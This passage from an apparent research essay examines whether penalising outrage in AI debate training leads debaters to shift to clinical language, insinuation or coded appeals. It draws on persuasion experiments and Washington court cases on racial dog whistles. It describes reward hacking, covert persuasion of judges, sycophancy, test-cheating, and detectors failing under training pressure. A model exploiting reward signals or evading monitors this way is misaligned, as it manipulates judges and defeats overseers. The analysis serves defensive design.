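| Jargon | Used technical or legalistic language that added no substance | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
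| Length | Gave longer speeches with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Together, the four styles moved verdicts 8.6 points towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right. No single style had a statistically significant effect, since each interval includes zero. With only 80 participants planned for each style, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of seven points.

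Jargon is the style closest to "remunerated procurement". In the worked example with a penalty weight of 0.2, clinical unthinkability scores higher than argument on the merits if its win rate is more than 2.2 percentage points higher. An advantage of 7.2 points would be more than enough, but the data are also consistent with jargon having no effect or reducing the win rate. The jargon in these debates also only made an accusation sound more expert. It did not make considering the other suspect seem improper, as the ethics-board line does with considering payment.

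The debates were also selected for effective rhetoric. Liu and colleagues had six language models judge each one, and kept it only if the rhetoric won over at least one model and put off none. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on a model. This selection matters less for debate training, because training also selects the speeches that work on a judge.

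A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the rhetoric. The researchers reused the opponent's speeches from the plain version, so an opponent facing a false dilemma could not point it out. The experiment measures how far wording sways a judge who hears both sides, but not how much of that effect a good reply would remove.

Recognising the manipulation may have helped participants resist it. When asked after the verdict, about 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and 48% of those who did had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the others. But participants who had rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. Research on exposing dog whistles is also mixed, so a designer cannot rely on recognition to protect a judge.

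Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke second may just have been harder.

Among the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A judge in the kidney debate has no physical evidence, such as a missing briefcase or a footprint, to settle the matter. People also seem to think worse of someone who considers putting a price on a life, while no one thinks worse of a reader for considering a second suspect. A style that shifts verdicts by a few points in a detective story could have a much larger effect, or none, when considering the other side feels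 shameful.

### What the other side corrects

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For supersonic aircraft, for example, participants decided whether US policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

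Participants picked an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A comparison group instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. That group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. This suggests that the opposing debater caused the improvement, although the debate group also started lower and had more room to improve.

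Results were similar on a topic about which people hold stronger views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, and could question the debaters after each round.

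| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49.3% kept it. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

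These findings on selective emphasis are encouraging because judges seem to make good use of an opponent's corrections. Misleading statistics are the kind of substitute for outrage that debate handles best.

These results are less informative about shame. Rahman and colleagues had two models classify the debaters' strategies, and both detected conflicting evidence in about two thirds of cases. Appeals to empathy, efforts to build rapport and personal stories were rare, so the opponent had little emotional pressure to correct. The debaters were also following prompts and had not been trained to win, so they may never have discovered tactics that such training would reward.

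A strong belief about masks also differs from a sacred value. Someone who is wrong about masks can change their answer after learning the facts. But better figures would not address the objection of someone who opposes using the statistics even if they are true, as the racial liberals did in the insurance experiment.

Evidence from training also favours having an opponent. Kenton and colleagues compared their mathematics debates with training a single model to please the same weak judge. The single model quickly learned to exploit the judge, while debate kept the judge's accuracy steady. Models exploited a still weaker judge faster, but adding another round of debate offset this. An extra round might also let the supporter of kidney payments answer an insinuation, though an insinuation, unlike faulty mathematics, may contain no error to point out.

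### When the judge is a model

Designers expect models to judge most training debates, so human judges' ability to correct themselves may not help much. The experiment on science and technology also used model judges, which received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
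| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of the models already knew the answers, which left debate little to correct. Gemma, a much smaller model, ended up slightly less accurate than a coin toss. The researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief about each topic. With these beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before debate to 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Models that kept the false belief may just have been following the instruction, so the setup only roughly imitates a person's conviction.

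Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. They reported that these judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people. Both figures are final scores, so they do not show how much the models learned from the debate.

A panel of judges may be harder to mislead than a single judge, but this depends on how the panel reaches its decision. In the science and technology experiment, when human judges' answers were combined by a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate in groups did not improve accuracy further.

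In discussions among three copies of the same model, judges who were outnumbered changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Outnumbered judges changed their answer more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). On panels that mixed different models, they did so more often when they were wrong.

This tendency to follow the majority could make model judges vulnerable to the ethics-board line, the claim that every respectable professional is on the other side. The comparison is loose, because the panel judges read real arguments from other judges, while the ethics-board claim comes from a debater trying to win. But if model judges did defer to the claimed majority, training would reward debaters for using the line even if it didn't fool people.

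### Debates about subjective questions

Carro and colleagues come closest to the subject matter of the kidney debate, with 145 mostly moral questions. Their debaters won more often when defending a position they had favoured beforehand, so a debater assigned a side it had not favoured might need rhetoric to win. The judge's behaviour suggests that rhetoric might not help much.

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. When both debaters wrote their speeches at the same time, it gave 24 verdicts on each question, across different pairs of debating models and with sides swapped. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question went to the same position, compared with about 58% if each verdict had been a coin toss. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part and that differences in style mattered little.

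Another explanation is that one side often had better arguments, since some of the dilemmas were deliberately easy. Either way, a debater would win few extra verdicts by replacing outrage with clinical language, and perhaps few by using outrage at all. But these debaters had no training in persuading this judge, and all were general-purpose models with broadly similar styles.

High agreement also doesn't show whether the judge weighed the question. A judge that treated payment for kidneys as unthinkable would reject it in all 24 debates, and so would a judge that found the arguments against it stronger every time. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary the scheme's benefits and see whether the verdict ever changed.

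Two other findings affect how an outrage penalty would work. Models arguing against their earlier position attacked the opposing argument more and cited more evidence. A classifier that mistook such attacks for outrage would penalise debaters more when they were assigned a side they disagreed with. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in most pairings, so an insinuation in the final speech could go unanswered and also benefit from that preference.

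### Covert persuasion in everyday use

The strongest evidence that covert persuasion is weak comes from a field experiment outside debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

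Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. When they treated a survey question about a basic income of $1,500 a month as an imaginary ballot, covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

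Much of the difference comes from how rarely the covert message appeared. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, whereas a debate judge reads almost entirely about the disputed topic. But rarity doesn't explain all of the difference, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received at least one covert argument. The covert passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation that mentioned the policy, compared with 212 in the open condition.

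A side experiment in the same study resembles debate more closely. Before the main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced view or an undisclosed favourable one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. An undisclosed slant can therefore have a moderate effect when the whole conversation is about the topic.

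In the experiment, "covert" meant that users did not know the chatbot was trying to change their minds. A debate judge knows that both debaters are trying to persuade, and a debater using a dog whistle or an insinuation hides only part of the message. The experiment suggests that arguing openly and at length is a powerful way to persuade, which gives a debater under an outrage penalty a good alternative to coded wording. It can't show how the two compare when an opponent answers both. The researchers chose basic income partly because few people have settled views on it, which makes it nearly the opposite of a sacred value.

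### Emotional and confident wording

If outrage doesn't persuade, a debater has no reason to disguise it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this possibility. In the main experiment, quiz takers earned money for correct answers while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success, who steered them towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and people 59.9% of the time. Claude was also better at leading them to wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%).

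The researchers used a program that rates wording from negative to positive, and found that quiz takers complied more with persuaders whose messages were more positive. Claude's messages were no more positive than those of the human persuaders, so tone could not explain Claude's advantage. The researchers write that they found no significant effect of emotional content on persuasion, but their results support only this narrower conclusion.

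If the same were true in debate, angry speeches might lose, and a debater would drop them even without a penalty. But the evidence is only a correlation, and a measure of positive and negative wording can't distinguish outrage from sadness or an ordinary complaint. The quiz also asked about things like trivia and forecasts, where "Only a monster would choose answer B" would have been ridiculous. In the kidney debate, that sentence might make the judge uneasy.

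Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", than the human persuaders did, and this accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of its advantage over them. A debater could therefore replace "monstrous" with "absolutely out of the question" and probably keep a low outrage score. The researchers caution that they only counted words, and that these counts may stand in for other features of Claude's writing.

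Quiz takers became more sceptical once they had caught Claude in an error. After an exchange in which it argued for a wrong answer and they stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, their compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. An opponent who exposes a debater's false certainty might make a judge more sceptical in the same way. But a judge who sees only one debate has less chance to learn this scepticism, and on a moral question may never find out that the certainty was misplaced.

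Model judges may respond to emotion differently from people. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) examines debates between people and a language model. Emotional appeals and personal stories were the human strategies most likely to shift the model's stance, and emotional appeals did so 40% of the time. People changed their stance most often (83%) after the model encouraged them to consider real organisations or sources, compared with 50% after it used logical appeals. The 83% and 50% figures come from an analysis that focused on participants who ended up changing their minds, so they don't measure how persuasive each strategy is in general.

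If the pattern holds, an outrage penalty would be more useful with a model judge than with a human one, because the model would otherwise reward more emotional speeches. A human judge might be more impressed by the mention of an ethics board, and the penalty would then miss the tactic that works better on human judges. However, inviting someone to consult an organisation is quite different from using its name to end the discussion.

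### A chatbot that changed moral judgments

Not all the evidence suggests that unannounced influence is weak. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below.

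Ratings moved in the intended direction both times. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Mild ratings, which only 26 people had given, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Discussions with the neutral chatbot did not change ratings significantly. The effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the offender was weaker and less consistent.

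Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, which would look like persuasion in this design. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, so Teng and colleagues also infer that participants were unaware of the influence. That is weak evidence, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion without finding it especially convincing.

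The result weakens the case that a debater must sound angry to change a moral judgment, but it does not show that calm wording can make an option unthinkable. In the lenient condition, the chatbot persuaded people to condemn less, and even in the strict condition it changed their ratings, not their willingness to consider an option. The participants also heard only one side, whereas a judge would hear an opponent argue the other. And most people can discuss whether a manager should have promoted a relative without feeling tainted, which is harder with a taboo trade-off.

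## Testing whether a penalty worked, and designing a better one

Suppose a designer trains debaters under an outrage penalty, and their average outrage score falls from 0.60 to 0.10. Because the score is part of the reward, training favors whatever lowers it most easily. The debaters may have stopped shaming the judge, learned to do it in clinical words, or begun exploiting a quirk in the classifier. To tell these outcomes apart, the designer needs measurements that did not affect the reward.

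### Three measures

A useful test would measure the wording, the tactic and the effect separately:

1. The outrage score is the classifier's average over all the speeches.
2. The claim count is the number of unthinkability claims per debate. Human annotators find them by asking whether a sentence gives a reason that could be outweighed or rules out weighing altogether.
3. The verdict shift is the number of percentage points by which a debater's win rate falls when someone rewrites its speeches plainly, with the same reasons.

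For the third measure, one group of judges reads the original speeches and another reads the rewrites. If the originals win 64% of the time and the rewrites win 55%, the original wording added 9 percentage points to the win rate.

Here is an invented result for two groups of debaters, both trained for the same number of steps:

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | With penalty | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
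| Outrage score | 0.60 | 0.10 | 83% |
| Unthinkability claims per debate | 3.0 | 2.7 | 10% |
| Verdict shift | 9 points | 8 points | 11% |

The style has changed by 83% and the function by about 10%. The verdict shift is about 3 points per claim in both groups, so the calm claims work roughly as well as the angry ones did, which is consistent with substitution.

If the claims fell to 0.3 and the shift to 1 point, the penalty would have worked. If the claims fell to 0.3 but the shift stayed at 8 points, the debaters would probably have found a tactic that the annotators weren't counting, such as insinuation. If the claims stayed at 2.7 but the shift fell to 1 point, debaters would still be calling options unthinkable, but this would no longer sway judges. The penalty would have worked, though someone looking only at the claim count would think it had failed.

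### How far to trust the numbers

Two annotators can agree on nearly every sentence but still often disagree about which ones are unthinkability claims. Suppose they read the same 1,000 sentences and each marks 50 as unthinkability claims, but only 25 of those are marked by both. They agree on 95% of the sentences, mostly because both left the same ones unmarked. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.47 (1 would be perfect agreement). A designer should report kappa as well as the percentage, and should expect it to be lowest on appeals to professional consensus and absolute rights.

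Annotators may also miss calm claims more often than angry ones, which would make a useless penalty look effective. If they catch 95% of angry claims and 60% of calm ones, and debaters still make three claims per debate but switch from angry to calm wording, the average count falls 37%, from 2.85 to 1.80, even though the tactic is just as common. To check for this, the designer can mix in pairs of sentences that make the same claim angrily and calmly, and compare how many of each the annotators find. The annotators shouldn't know which debaters had the penalty.

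Measuring the verdict shift precisely takes many judges. If 1,000 people read the originals and another 1,000 read the rewrites, an observed shift of 8 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 12 points. This is enough to show that the wording still matters, but not to distinguish 8 points from 9. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9 points to 8 would require about 78,000 judges for each of the experiment's four versions (original and rewritten, with and without the penalty). Detecting a fall from 9 points to 4.5 would require about 3,900 per version, and a fall from 9 to zero just under 1,000.

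These figures assume that each person judges one debate, that win rates are near 50%, and that the debates vary. If a thousand people judged the same four debates, the result would be precise for those four but might not hold for others. Using model judges would cost less, but the results might not hold for human judges.

Rewriting is probably the weakest part of the test, because it is hard to change a speech's wording without changing its reasons. "No medical ethics board would review remunerated procurement" is both a dismissal and a factual prediction. Deleting it removes a piece of evidence, and changing it to "Ethics boards have examined payment and rejected it" adds one. Two people who don't know which version is the original could list the reasons in each, and the designer could discard any pair of versions whose lists differ.

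Plain rewriting might also make any speech duller. The designer can measure this by rewriting speeches that contain no unthinkability claims. If those speeches lose 3 points, the true shifts in the example are 6 and 5 points, and the fall is 17% instead of 11%. The opponent should write a new reply to each version, since a reply to the "monster" line makes no sense if nobody has used that line.

Even a careful rewrite in plain language won't expose selective emphasis, because it leaves out the same facts as the original speech. To test for that, the rewriter has to add the missing facts. To test for insinuation, the designer needs one version without the remark and another that states the accusation openly.

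### Spelling out implied claims

If debaters do move to calm wording, the designer could have a model write out what each speech implies and run the outrage classifier on that text. "My opponent has not said who would be selling" would become something like "My opponent is hiding a plan to exploit the poor," which is easier to recognise as blame.

*Social Bias Frames* (2019) developed this approach for prejudice in social media posts. Its 150,000 annotations record whether a post is offensive, whether the writer meant it to be, which group it targets and, in free text, what it implies about that group. Models of the time could classify offensiveness fairly well but were worse at writing the implications, especially when an implication shared few words with the post. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) later built a benchmark for understanding implicit hate speech. Models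 have improved a great deal since then, but calm insinuations in a debate may still be hard for them because these also share few words with what they imply.

The method might not need to be very accurate. In the earlier worked example, at a penalty weight of 0.2, insinuation earned 0.61 and argument on the merits earned 0.57. Suppose an insinuation scores 0.70 for outrage once the model spells it out. Argument on the merits then earns more if the model catches at least 30% of insinuations and never finds one where there is none. If the model reads an accusation into one honest speech in ten, it has to catch about 40%.

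Those invented accusations are the main drawback. A debater who points out that a payment scheme has no eligibility rule may mean only that, but it can't deny a meaning that someone else has written for it. Debaters might learn not to point out gaps at all, which would remove a useful kind of criticism.

### Updating the penalty or withholding the reward

A designer can also add a penalty for each substitute as it appears. Baldo and colleagues automated this and got better writing, although new bad habits kept emerging. As the list of penalties grows, more honest speeches are penalized by mistake. If ten checks each wrongly flag 2% of honest speeches, and their errors are unrelated, about 18% of honest speeches will lose some reward.

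Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, search for the substitutes in advance. They train one model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model by exploiting its faults. A second model, the Auditor, learns to tell these exploits from good answers by reading the numbers the reward model computes internally. The Hacker also earns more when it deceives the Auditor, so both improve together. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and use it while training a fresh model, whose reward is:

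**reward = reward model's score × A^γ**

A is the Auditor's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward.

They tried this on sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), needlessly long answers, and cheating on programming tests. These are the results for one of their three models, including a comparison in which they used the Hacker's output to retrain the reward model:

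| Habit | Before training | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The reward model barely separated good answers from exploits, with average scores of 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. After the adjustment, good answers kept about 80% of their reward and exploits kept 5–7%.

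In a debate, this would mean multiplying the verdict by the auditor's estimate. With γ = 2 and those same averages, argument on the merits would earn about 0.58 × 0.79 = 0.46, and insinuation about 0.62 × 0.04 = 0.03. A bland speech that won 45% of the time would earn 0.36. A debater that lost would get nothing for being polite, which is an advantage over the outrage penalty, since that penalty favored bland speeches when λ was high.

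However, the auditor has to learn from examples of good and bad persuasion. Beigi and colleagues checked their good examples against objective measures of the task, which a moral debate lacks. Their Auditor also uses a reward model's internal activity, so the debate's judge would have to be a model. It transferred well between sycophancy and length but much less well to or from cheating on tests, with AUCs of .55 to .62. An auditor trained on open shaming might therefore miss insinuation. The Auditor also wrongly flagged 4.4–6.8% of good answers, so a debater could win fairly and still receive almost no reward.

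### Asking for a plain restatement

Designers could change the debate rules to help the opponent, rather than add another term to the reward. Once per debate, each debater could pick a sentence from the other side's speech and demand a plain restatement. The other debater would have to say what the sentence claims and give a reason for the claim, or withdraw the sentence.

The debater who used the ethics-board line could answer this demand by saying, "Boards have considered paying donors and rejected it because poor donors can't freely refuse." The judge would then have a reason to weigh. If the debater could only repeat that no serious person discusses the matter, the judge would see that the debater had given no reason. A debater who had insinuated something would have to make the accusation openly or drop it. The demand should carry no outrage penalty, since making it may require quoting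 something offensive.

The rule uses some of each side's space, and a debater could waste its opponent's time by demanding a restatement of something already clear. Allowing only one demand limits this, but a debater who insinuates five things then has to defend only one. Someone must also decide whether the restatement answers the demand. The rule would do little about covert dog whistles, because a phrase like "the dignity of the person" has a plain meaning that the debater can give. Researchers would have to test whether judges discount a withdrawn accusation. The experiments in which people corrected too little after someone translated a euphemism suggest that some of the accusation's effect would remain.

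### Scoring the effect on the judge

Since the designer cares about what a speech does to the judge, the reward could subtract the verdict shift itself:

**R = W − μs**

Here s is the speech's chance of winning minus that of its plain rewrite, and μ sets how much of this difference the debater loses. If clinical unthinkability wins 66% of the time and its plain version 58%, s is 0.08. At μ = 1, the average reward is 0.66 − 0.08 = 0.58, the same as the plain version would have earned. A designer who wants that result could have the judge read the plain version instead.

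This treats angry and calm shaming alike, which no style penalty does. But it at least doubles the judging, and because a single verdict gives almost no information about s, the designer would need a model judge that gives probabilities. A debater could also learn to phrase an insinuation so that the rewriter wrongly keeps it as a reason. And plain rewriting removes good explanation along with bad pressure. If a clear example helps the judge understand surgical risk, the debater would lose reward for explaining it well.

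### Instructing the judge

The easiest fix is to tell the judge that "no decent or competent person would consider this" is not a reason, and to give the claim no weight unless the debater supports it with one. With a model judge, this takes a few lines in the prompt, and the designer can compare verdicts with and without them. A judge might overcorrect, though, and dismiss a well-argued claim that something is absolutely wrong.

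Courts rely on instructions of this kind but have some doubts about them. In the murder trial reviewed in *State v. Monday* (Washington Supreme Court, 2011), the prosecutor improperly told the jury how careful the state is to avoid convicting innocent people. The trial judge invited the defence to propose a corrective instruction but acknowledged that it "would simply highlight what was said."

### How Washington courts judge coded appeals

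The same case led to a rule about coded language. The prosecutor told the jury that "black folk don't testify against black folk", and he pronounced "police" as "po-leese" while questioning a Black witness. The Washington Supreme Court found that the pronunciation's only purpose was to remind jurors of the witness's race. It reversed the conviction and held that courts must reverse a conviction when a prosecutor "flagrantly or apparently intentionally" appeals to racial bias against a defendant, unless the state proves beyond a reasonable doubt that this did not affect the verdict.

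The Washington Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Zamora* (2022) shows why the word "apparently" matters. Joseph Zamora, who is Latino, was on trial for assaulting police officers. During an hour of jury selection, the prosecutor brought up border security, illegal immigration and crimes by undocumented immigrants at least ten times. He never mentioned Zamora's ethnicity, and the case had nothing to do with immigration. The court asked whether an objective observer could see the questions as an appeal to prejudice about Latinos, not what the prosecutor had intended. It defined this observer as someone who knows the history of discrimination in the United States and that bias can be unconscious. The court considered the apparent purpose of the remarks, whether they had a basis in the evidence, and how often the prosecutor made them.

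Zamora's lawyer had not objected, but the court refused to treat his silence as a sign that the questions were harmless, because lawyers may keep quiet for fear of alienating jurors or annoying the judge. The court also made the earlier rule stricter, holding that nothing can cure the harm from such an appeal and that the conviction must therefore be overturned.

The Washington Supreme Court's *Henderson v. Thompson*, decided later in 2022, extended the test to civil cases. Janelle Henderson, a Black woman, sought about $3.5 million after a white driver, Alicia Thompson, hit her car from behind. Thompson's lawyer called Henderson "combative" and "confrontational" and described her own client as "intimidated and emotional". The jury awarded $9,200. The trial judge thought the words were fair because they fitted Henderson's testimony. The Supreme Court held that a neutral explanation does not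 cancel the effect of language that evokes a stereotype, here the "angry Black woman". If an observer could view race as a factor in the verdict, the judge must hold a hearing, presume that race was a factor, and let the side that benefited try to prove otherwise. The court granted Henderson such a hearing but not a new trial.

Experienced judges disagreed about the same transcript. Thompson's lawyer had also suggested that Henderson wanted a windfall, and that three Black witnesses had coordinated their testimony because each called Henderson the "life of the party". The majority counted both arguments as appeals to racial stereotypes. Justice Gordon McCloud, who agreed with the result, thought both were ordinary attacks on credibility, supported by the evidence. Annotators of debate speeches are likely to disagree in similar ways.

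The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's appeal. In *Thompson v. Henderson*, Justice Alito (2023) agreed with that decision for procedural reasons but criticised the test. He argued that it heavily penalises standard arguments when the parties are of particular races, and he doubted that anyone could prove that unconscious bias had no effect on a jury. The same problem would arise in AI debate if a designer presumed that calm language had swayed the judge, because the debater would have to prove that it hadn't and couldn't rerun the debate to do so.

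Washington's lower courts have since limited the test. In the Washington Court of Appeals' *Simbulan v. Northwest Hospital and Medical Center*, a couple from the Philippines lost a case over the death of their newborn son and asked for a hearing. The hospital's lawyer had mentioned the Philippines several times, but the mother's earlier delivery there was part of her medical history. The court refused the hearing because "could" in the test "cannot mean always". It worried that some people would otherwise hide their backgrounds to protect a verdict, and others would bring theirs up to get a second chance if they lost. A badly designed test would give debaters the same two incentives.

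The Washington Court of Appeals contrasted this with the Washington Supreme Court's *State v. Bagby* (2023). The prosecutor there kept using the word "nationality" to set a Black defendant apart from other witnesses, and called every witness a good Samaritan except the only Black one. An outrage classifier would not flag this praise, because the message lies in whom the prosecutor left out.

Owens (2025), in *The Objective Observer*, reviewed every decision from 2018 to 2024 that cited the three cases behind the rule and found "zero evidence" that the rule had weakened lawyers' advocacy. This is a useful answer to Alito, but court decisions don't show what lawyers decided to leave out.

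The test is attractive for AI debate because it doesn't require deciding what a model intended. Annotators could use the factors from *Zamora* and ask what purpose a remark serves, whether the evidence supports it and how often the debater returns to it. They would also need a written account of what the observer knows, such as the religious use of "the dignity of the person". Such an account may be harder to agree on than the history of racial discrimination.

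The courts' two-step process is also worth copying. Meeting a low threshold leads to a hearing, and only the hearing can lead to a new trial. Suppose 100 of 1,000 speeches contain the tactic, and a quick screen flags 90 of them along with 180 honest ones. If a closer review upholds 90% of the correct flags and clears 90% of the mistaken ones, the designer penalises 81 speeches correctly and 18 wrongly. Using the screen alone would have penalised all 180 honest speeches it flagged. This assumes that the reviewers don't repeat the screen's mistakes.

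### Speech that a penalty would wrongly discourage

Any outrage penalty risks punishing accurate reports of atrocities. In a debate about whether to prosecute a militia, a debater might say, "The guards shot the prisoners and buried them in a ditch." The statement is factual, but a classifier might score it 0.55 if such words appeared mostly in angry posts in its training data. "There were fatalities during the transfer" might score 0.05. At a penalty weight of 0.2, a debater using the accurate sentence would have to win ten percentage points more often to earn the same reward. These scores are invented, but a gap in this direction would train the debater to use a euphemism that hides who killed whom. A designer can check for this problem before training begins by scoring a set of true, unemotional accounts of terrible events.

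Penalties create a similar problem for sincere moral claims, and it is worse when one side deserves condemnation. If the question is whether a government may torture prisoners, the debater against torture has more reason to sound appalled, so a penalty that applies the same formula to both sides will usually lower that debater's score more. A debater trained with this penalty will have learned to describe torture mildly, so the judge may never notice the problem.

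Dialect is another source of error. If annotators mistake an unfamiliar way of speaking for anger, the classifier will learn the same mistake. The trial in *Monday* shows why word lists can't solve this. In the court's transcript, the prosecutor says "po-leese" to draw attention to the witness's race, and she later says it in answering his questions. Language models usually write standard English, so in AI debate the problem would mostly affect quoted testimony and any human debaters. Designers can test for it by writing the same speech in several dialects and comparing the scores.

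A rule that treats composure as a sign of good faith will also favour people whom others already see as composed, and those with less at stake. In *Henderson*, the Washington Supreme Court noted that the stereotype of the angry Black woman affects how Black women can express reasonable anger. AI debaters can learn to sound calm, but the people they speak for may not. Suppose a donor cheated by a broker writes, "They lied to me and left me to rot," and the broker's lawyer writes of "an unsatisfactory post-operative experience". A debater would lose reward for quoting the donor but not for quoting the lawyer.

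Exempting quotations would fix that case, but a debater could then get around the penalty by quoting the angriest witness they can find calling the other side monstrous. Limiting the length of quotations would help a little. Asking annotators whether the quoted person had direct experience of the matter would also help a little, but it would give them another judgment to disagree about.

### The case for leaving style alone

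Given these drawbacks, a designer might do better to have no style penalty. A penalty that removes the word "monster" but leaves the tactic makes the overseer's work harder, because open outrage is easier to see. When the outrage is open, the opponent knows what to answer, the judge may notice the pressure, and anyone reviewing transcripts can count the inflammatory words.

The designer could instead leave the classifier's score out of the reward and use it only to find debates that need a closer look. In the coding experiments, a word-based detector failed once a model was trained against it, while a monitor outside the reward kept working. An outrage score that no debater has an incentive to lower should stay informative longer, though it may drift if judges come to prefer calmer speeches.

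One can also object to the penalty on principle, because anger can be the right response to cruelty and can show a judge how serious a wrong is in a way that a list of consequences doesn't. A designer who penalises anger takes a position on how people should argue about morality and builds it into a system meant to help others decide moral questions. Because that position is in the reward formula, neither side can challenge it during the debate the way an opponent can challenge an angry claim.

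These arguments are weaker if outrage wins many debates. An opponent's reply may not help a judge who has stopped listening, and if model judges respond strongly to emotional appeals, training without a penalty could produce debates with little else in them. The experiment with the AI prosecutor also suggests that penalties can reduce a tactic without shifting it elsewhere, although that penalty was on manipulation itself and not on tone.

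A designer could also want civility itself, because people may refuse to judge page after page of abuse. An ordinary outrage penalty might work well for that, and the fall from 0.60 to 0.10 would then fairly measure its success.
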